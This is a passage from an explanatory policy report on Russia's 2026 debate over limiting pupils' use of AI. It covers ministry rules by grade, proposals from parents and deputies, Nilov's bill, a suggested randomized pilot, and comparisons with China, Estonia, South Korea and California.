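| Managing AI | Decides which tasks to give to AI | Writes the essay alone, has AI format the references |
| Designing AI | Explores how people build AI systems | Trains a simple program to sort photographs |

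The examples are illustrative and are not part of the draft. Muzaev's distinction between a helper and a replacement belongs mostly under managing AI, which includes deciding, based on the task, whether to use AI at all. The topics Kostenko listed belong mostly under engaging with AI, with some knowledge of how it works. The Russian course could therefore cover much of the framework but give little time to the part Muzaev cares about.

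The OECD plans to test some of these skills in PISA 2029, in an assessment called Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy. Pupils aged 15 will use simulated search engines, social media and chatbots. A computer can record what they do, so the test can show whether pupils check a claim, which is much better than asking them whether they usually do.

The PISA test is of limited use as a measure of Russian policy because its results are not due until 2031 and the OECD no longer runs PISA in Russia. Pupils also know that they are being assessed, so those who sensibly refuse a chatbot's help during the test may still accept it at home.

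Russia could get a better answer sooner from its own pilot. From 1,000 schools that wanted to join in January, the ministry could choose half by lot to start then. The other half would be a fair comparison group until September. In May, pupils in both groups could do a homework assignment with AI available and take a test on the same material without it. Comparing the test results would show whether the lessons had improved learning, and volunteers' chat records would show whether pupils had asked the AI for help or for answers.

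Pupils in one school resemble each other, so a trial needs more of them than it would if chance assigned each child separately. The standard error of the effect is about

√{(4/N) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]},

where N is the number of pupils, m is the number tested in each school and ρ measures how alike schoolmates are. With 25 pupils in each of the 1,000 schools and ρ = 0.15, it comes to about 0.027 standard deviations. The trial could then reliably detect an effect of about 0.08, roughly what good educational programmes achieve.

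Kravtsov has described the pilot as a way to prepare teachers and textbooks, and has not mentioned a comparison group. Once every school starts the course in September 2027, Russia will have no schools without it to use as a comparison.

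## What limits on pupils' use of AI are proposed in Russia and adopted abroad?

Most of the Russians who called for limits in 2026 wanted to control how children use AI, how long they spend on it or which services they use. Muzaev was not answering a campaign for a complete ban when he said in Murmansk that nobody could ban AI. The Education Ministry had published its own limits a month earlier.

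### The Education Ministry's rules by grade

The ministry's recommendations, which Agranovich summarised on 26 September 2026, treat pupils differently according to their grade.

| Grades | Usual ages | What pupils may do with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 7–10 | Use it only with a teacher's help |
| 5–9 | 11–15 | With the teacher's permission, find and organise information, get hard ideas explained, make diagrams, test hypotheses |
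| 10–11 | 16–17 | All of this, plus analyse data, build forecasting models and automate calculations for projects |

Pupils of any age may not use AI in exams or other tasks where they have to show their own knowledge. They also may not pass off a text or project created entirely by AI as their own.

Teachers can go further and restrict AI in tasks meant to develop analysis, argument or creative thinking, according to RIA Novosti. Leaving this decision to them makes sense because they know the purpose of each task.

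Teachers should also check everything AI produces for them, mark it "Created with AI" and tell parents that they use it. They may not upload marks or personal data, and they need separate parental consent that spells out the risks before uploading anything that could identify a child. Services built on Russian models get priority.

The ban on "entirely" AI-made work is easy to evade, because a pupil who rewrites three sentences of a generated essay can say that AI did not write all of it. The permission rule is also hard to follow at home. A 13-year-old who wants AI to explain photosynthesis in the evening cannot ask the biology teacher for permission first, so teachers would have to give general permission at the start of the year. These limits are recommendations, not law, so their effect depends largely on whether schools adopt them.

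### Proposals from parents and politicians

Two days after the ministry explained its rules, Yuri Obolonsky, co-chair of the National Parents' Committee, called for a ban on schoolchildren using AI for more than an hour a day. Life.ru reported the proposal, citing an interview with the news site Abzats. Obolonsky cited dependence on AI and the strain on children's minds. He said children start immersing themselves in the virtual world at three or four, and if they spend more than an hour a day there, the internet gradually becomes the main place where they talk to people and find their interests.

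Obolonsky thinks the limit would be simple to enforce. Mobile operators and internet providers would offer a children's mode, with special SIM cards that allow an hour online and block calls from strangers. But this would limit all internet use, not just AI, so a child who spent the hour watching videos could not then use a chatbot for schoolwork. A home internet provider also cannot easily tell which family member is online.

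A daily cap would also restrict the wrong pupils. A pupil who used a chatbot's hints to work through ten equations, at six minutes each, would use up the whole hour, while one who copied all ten answers might need only five minutes.

In 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no fall in heavy gaming afterwards. Their data did not separate children from adults, so they may have missed a fall among children, but the result still gives some reason to doubt that a daily cap applied through a SIM card would work.

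Anatoly Wasserman, a deputy in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, told the site NEWS.ru on 12 September that using AI at school deprives children of the chance to develop independent thought, the state broadcaster RT reported. He thinks AI should only ever be an aid because it provides neither reliable knowledge nor a guarantee of correct reasoning. He said it is impossible to keep children away from AI completely, but he wants them to learn to reason without "machine crutches" first.

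Wasserman made two of the same points more than six weeks before Muzaev did in Murmansk, though he sounded much less cheerful about them. The two men differ mainly on timing. Wasserman wants children to be able to think without AI before they start using it, while Muzaev wants adults to teach them to use it and did not say when to start.

Another deputy, Anton Nemkin, warned in an interview with RT on 5 October that if AI regularly does a pupil's work, the results may look better while the pupil's knowledge gets weaker. That is a fair description of what happened in the Turkish trial. He also worried that children would get used to asking for a hint at once and lose the ability to keep working on a hard problem.

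Nemkin opposed a complete ban and recommended measured use with a clear purpose. In his view, a child should try the problem alone first, then ask AI for a hint or to check their reasoning. The child must not copy a finished answer, and must be able to verify AI's answer and explain it in their own words. Parents don't need to read every chat or try to block all contact with AI, but could ask now and then whether the child could solve a similar problem without it.

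This is close to what Muzaev said later that month, but easier to follow, because a parent can check whether a child tried first. If AI is allowed "as a helper", the child decides what counts as help.

On 29 October, the day Muzaev spoke in Murmansk, Alexander Sidyakin also opposed a ban. Sidyakin chairs the Duma's new committee on digital development and AI. According to Life.ru, he said that how far a child may use AI is more a question for parents than for the state, and that giving up AI would be a step back because it helps people get scientific and medical information. He did not mention Muzaev, and there is no sign that either man was responding to the other.

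Their reasons also differ. Muzaev argued that a ban would fail, whereas Sidyakin argued that the state should not impose one. Sidyakin's position would still let parents forbid chatbots at home. But many parents do not know whether their children use AI, so leaving the choice to parents will often mean that the child decides.

In March, Natalya Kaspersky, who chairs the information-security company InfoWatch, said that a working group under the Federation Council, the upper house, was drafting "sanitary rules" for AI in schools and universities, according to ForkLog's *Russia Considers Limiting AI Use in Education* (2026), which cited Vedomosti. She did not specify the measures. She warned that "we risk producing a completely uneducated generation." As evidence, she said that about 25% of students use AI to write papers, according to the plagiarism-checking service Antiplagiat, and that 87%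 admit to using it in some way.

Her figures concern students, so they are weak grounds for a rule about ten-year-olds. The 87% also includes people who only asked for an explanation. Pyotr Ototsky, of the presidential academy RANEPA, replied that many foreign universities banned AI in 2023 and lifted the restrictions a year or two later. Timofey Voronin, a lecturer at Moscow State University, thought the main problem was that students use AI badly and leave invented sources and names in their work. Better skills would prevent those errors but would not stop students from copying.

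### Nilov's bill

Yaroslav Nilov's proposal is the only one of these known to exist as a draft law. In June 2026 Nilov, who then chaired the Duma's labour committee, proposed requiring educational institutions to use only verified state AI systems and to protect pupils' personal data, the news agency Prime reported.

He presented the rule as a way to encourage the use of AI, though it sounds strict. He wanted clear rules "so as not to slap people's hands" or frighten them, because without rules people use AI at their own risk or are afraid to use it. RT also reported his view that people should not fear competition from AI. A teacher unsure whether it is legal to put a pupil's essay into a chatbot might well welcome a list of approved systems.

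The last known step on the bill was in June, when Nilov sent the draft to the government for comment. There is no sign that he has since introduced it in the Duma, which has new members after the September election.

It is also unclear which systems would qualify. A framework law on AI that the Federation Council approved on 17 July distinguishes "sovereign" models, which use only Russian components, from "national" ones, which may include open foreign components. Goncharuk reported in Rossiyskaya Gazeta that a Digital Ministry official gave Sber's GigaChat as an example of a sovereign model and YandexGPT as an example of a national one. Neither category means "state", and Yandex is a private company. Both kinds of model must also conform to "traditional spiritual and moral values", and in late October Sidyakin was still expecting the regulation on how to check this.

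Nilov may have meant a system that the state builds for schools. No such system exists yet, and the ministry's own model is not due until September 2027, so a strict rule that took effect earlier could leave schools with nothing to use. Senator Artem Sheikin supports a special AI for pupils but wants schools to introduce it gradually.

Nilov's own party, the nationalist LDPR, has since made a looser proposal. In September its leader, Leonid Slutsky, proposed that the government give educational institutions free subscriptions to Russian and vetted foreign AI services to reduce digital inequality and teach people to work with AI, Izvestia reported. Even a vetted foreign service seems unlikely to count as a verified state system.

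The bill covers only institutions, so it could determine what pupils see on screen in an informatics lesson, but they could still open ChatGPT at home.

### Judgement, dependence and data

Supporters of limits have better arguments than some of their proposals suggest. One is that young children do not know enough to judge a chatbot's answers. If a chatbot told a nine-year-old that ½ + ⅓ = ⅖, the child might well believe it, because adding the tops and the bottoms looks right. A 12-year-old is more likely to notice that ⅖ is less than the ½ they started with.

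However, chatbots now rarely make such mistakes, and older pupils can also have poor judgement. The Estonian pupils who accepted about half of ChatGPT's wrong suggestions were in their final year of school. If poor judgement justified a ban, it would also justify one for 17-year-olds studying an unfamiliar subject.

The better reason for an age limit is that young children who use chatbots could miss out on practice, even if every answer they got were correct. Few trials have tested this, but waiting seems less risky than starting early. Children lose little by first using a chatbot alone at 11 instead of 8, since chatbots are easy to learn, but they may have a lot to catch up on if they have hardly written a paragraph unaided by 11.

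An age limit mainly disadvantages children whose parents cannot help with homework. For them, a chatbot may be the only source of explanations in the evening. The ministry's rule for grades 1–4 reduces this problem by allowing pupils to use AI with a teacher, but teachers are not there when pupils do homework at home.

Another argument is that children may become dependent early. Obolonsky and Nemkin both speak of dependence, but Obolonsky fears that a child will come to live online, while Nemkin fears that a child will ask for help without trying first. Experiments on learning give more support to Nemkin's fear. Kravtsov has also warned that uncontrolled use of AI can harm pupils' results, according to Izvestia. But it is unknown whether children who start using AI early become more dependent than those who start at 15.

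Depending on help is not always bad. A child learning to read depends on a parent to sound out the hard words, and most children grow out of this, partly because the parent gradually stops helping. An ordinary chatbot will give the whole answer whenever the child asks, so an adult or the software's designer has to decide when to withdraw the help. Unlike a limit on minutes, Nemkin's rule of trying first does this in a simple way.

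The case for protecting pupils' data is the easiest to accept. A teacher who pastes a list of 25 children and their marks into a chatbot gives a company information the children never agreed to share. A pupil may reveal more by pasting in an essay about a parent's illness. The family then has little control over who reads the text or how long the company keeps it.

A school can protect pupils' data without giving up AI if teachers remove names and the school uses accounts that do not identify pupils. Official approval does not make a system safe. In December 2024 a hacker broke into PowerSchool, an American company whose software keeps records for thousands of schools, and stole data on tens of millions of pupils, even though their schools were using the system they were supposed to use. A single Russian model for all schools would keep pupils' chats away from American and Chinese companies,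 but it would also gather them in one place, where a single breach could affect millions of children.

### What other countries have chosen

China's rules are the closest to Russia's. In May 2025 its education authorities issued guidelines that forbid primary pupils, roughly ages 6 to 12, to use open-ended text and image generators on their own, though teachers may use them in class. Junior secondary pupils may explore how AI produces its answers and whether they make sense. Senior secondary pupils may use it more freely for research and learn the technical principles behind it. No pupil may copy AI's output into homework or exam answers.

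The guidelines rely mainly on schools and local authorities to enforce this by keeping lists of approved tools and controlling the data that goes into them. As in Russia, this can work on school computers but not on a parent's phone. Alongside these limits, Beijing has required at least eight hours of AI lessons a year since autumn 2025, starting in the first year of primary school. No published results appear to show whether the age limits changed how children use AI or how much they learn.

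Like Muzaev, Estonia started from the fact that most pupils already use chatbots, and it decided to give them a better one. Its AI Leap programme began in September 2025 with about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11, mostly aged 16 to 18, and their teachers. Estonia planned to add vocational schools and new tenth-graders in 2026. A foundation set up by the state and private companies runs the programme, and teachers get training as well as the tools.

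In Estonia, researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI on a version of ChatGPT for schools that tends to answer pupils with questions instead of solutions. The limit is in effect built into the software, though pupils can still open another chatbot. Researchers are studying its effects, but no result yet appears to show that the pupils learn more. Even if it helped 17-year-olds, that would be weak evidence that it would help nine-year-olds.

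South Korea moved earlier and on a larger scale, introducing AI textbooks in March 2025 in mathematics, English and informatics for some grades, starting with children of about nine. The textbooks were mainly digital courses that tracked each pupil's answers and adjusted the exercises, rather than chatbots. The government had planned to make them compulsory, but after protests it let schools choose for the first year, and about a third adopted them.

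Teachers complained about errors and extra work, and parents worried about screen time and data. In August 2025, two months after a change of government, the National Assembly changed the software's legal status from textbook to optional supplementary material. The number of schools using it fell from roughly 4,100 in the first term to 2,100 in the second. Publishers, which had invested heavily, were furious.

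A few months of patchy use could not show whether pupils did better, so Korea's retreat is weak evidence on whether AI helps pupils learn, though it is often described as proof that AI in schools failed. It does show how a government can lose the support of teachers and parents by buying AI tools before testing them. The retreat is also not a ban, and Korean pupils can still ask ChatGPT about their homework.

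The United States has no single national policy. In 2025, lawmakers in 21 states proposed more than 50 bills on AI in education, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit organisation cited in *States Put ‘Unprecedented’ Attention on AI’s Role in Schools* (Langreo, 2026). Many such bills never become law.

California has passed a law that applies beyond schools. Since January 2026, companies that offer companion chatbots, which can act as a friend or partner, have had to make them remind users known to be under 18 at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The companies must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit material for these users. People harmed by a violation can sue. On the day he signed the law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, partly because he feared it could amount to a ban on chatbots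 for minors.

California's law addresses the kind of dependence that worries Obolonsky, but it regulates companies instead of restricting children or their SIM cards. The reminder it requires is a weak measure because a teenager can dismiss it immediately, and it does nothing about copied essays. Starting in July 2027, companies must report annually on how they handle suicidal users, so even that evidence is not yet available.

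| Place | Rule | Ages | Who enforces it | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | No independent use of open-ended generators in primary school, more freedom later | About 6–18 | Schools and local authorities, with lists of approved tools | None published on learning |
| Estonia | Schools provide chatbots and train teachers | About 16–18 | No ban to enforce; the school version limits direct answers | Research under way |
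| South Korea | AI textbooks are optional extras | From about 9 | Each school decides | Use fell by half |
| California | Break reminders and content safeguards in companion chatbots | Under 18 | Users can sue companies | Too early to tell |

### Could Russia be the first?

Muzaev said he would like Russia to be "the very first" to solve the problem. China, however, set rules that divided pupils by school stage 16 months before the Russian ministry explained its own, very similar limits. Estonia began its programme to give pupils a specially adapted chatbot two years before the planned presentation of Russia's school model.

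Russia's new course is due to take 17 to 34 hours a year from grade 5, while Beijing asks for at least eight. The extra hours are an advantage only if the lessons change what pupils do, and South Korea's experience is a reason not to assume that a large, early programme is a success.

None of these places has solved the problem, which would mean showing that children who have AI at home can still write, calculate and reason without it. Estonia may be best placed to show this for older teenagers, because thousands of its pupils use a known tool and researchers are studying them. But its programme starts at grade 10, and the hardest cases are younger. Russia's rules and its course both cover pupils from 11 to 15. If Russia measured what these pupils could do without AI and published the results, it could still provide an early answer that other countries need.
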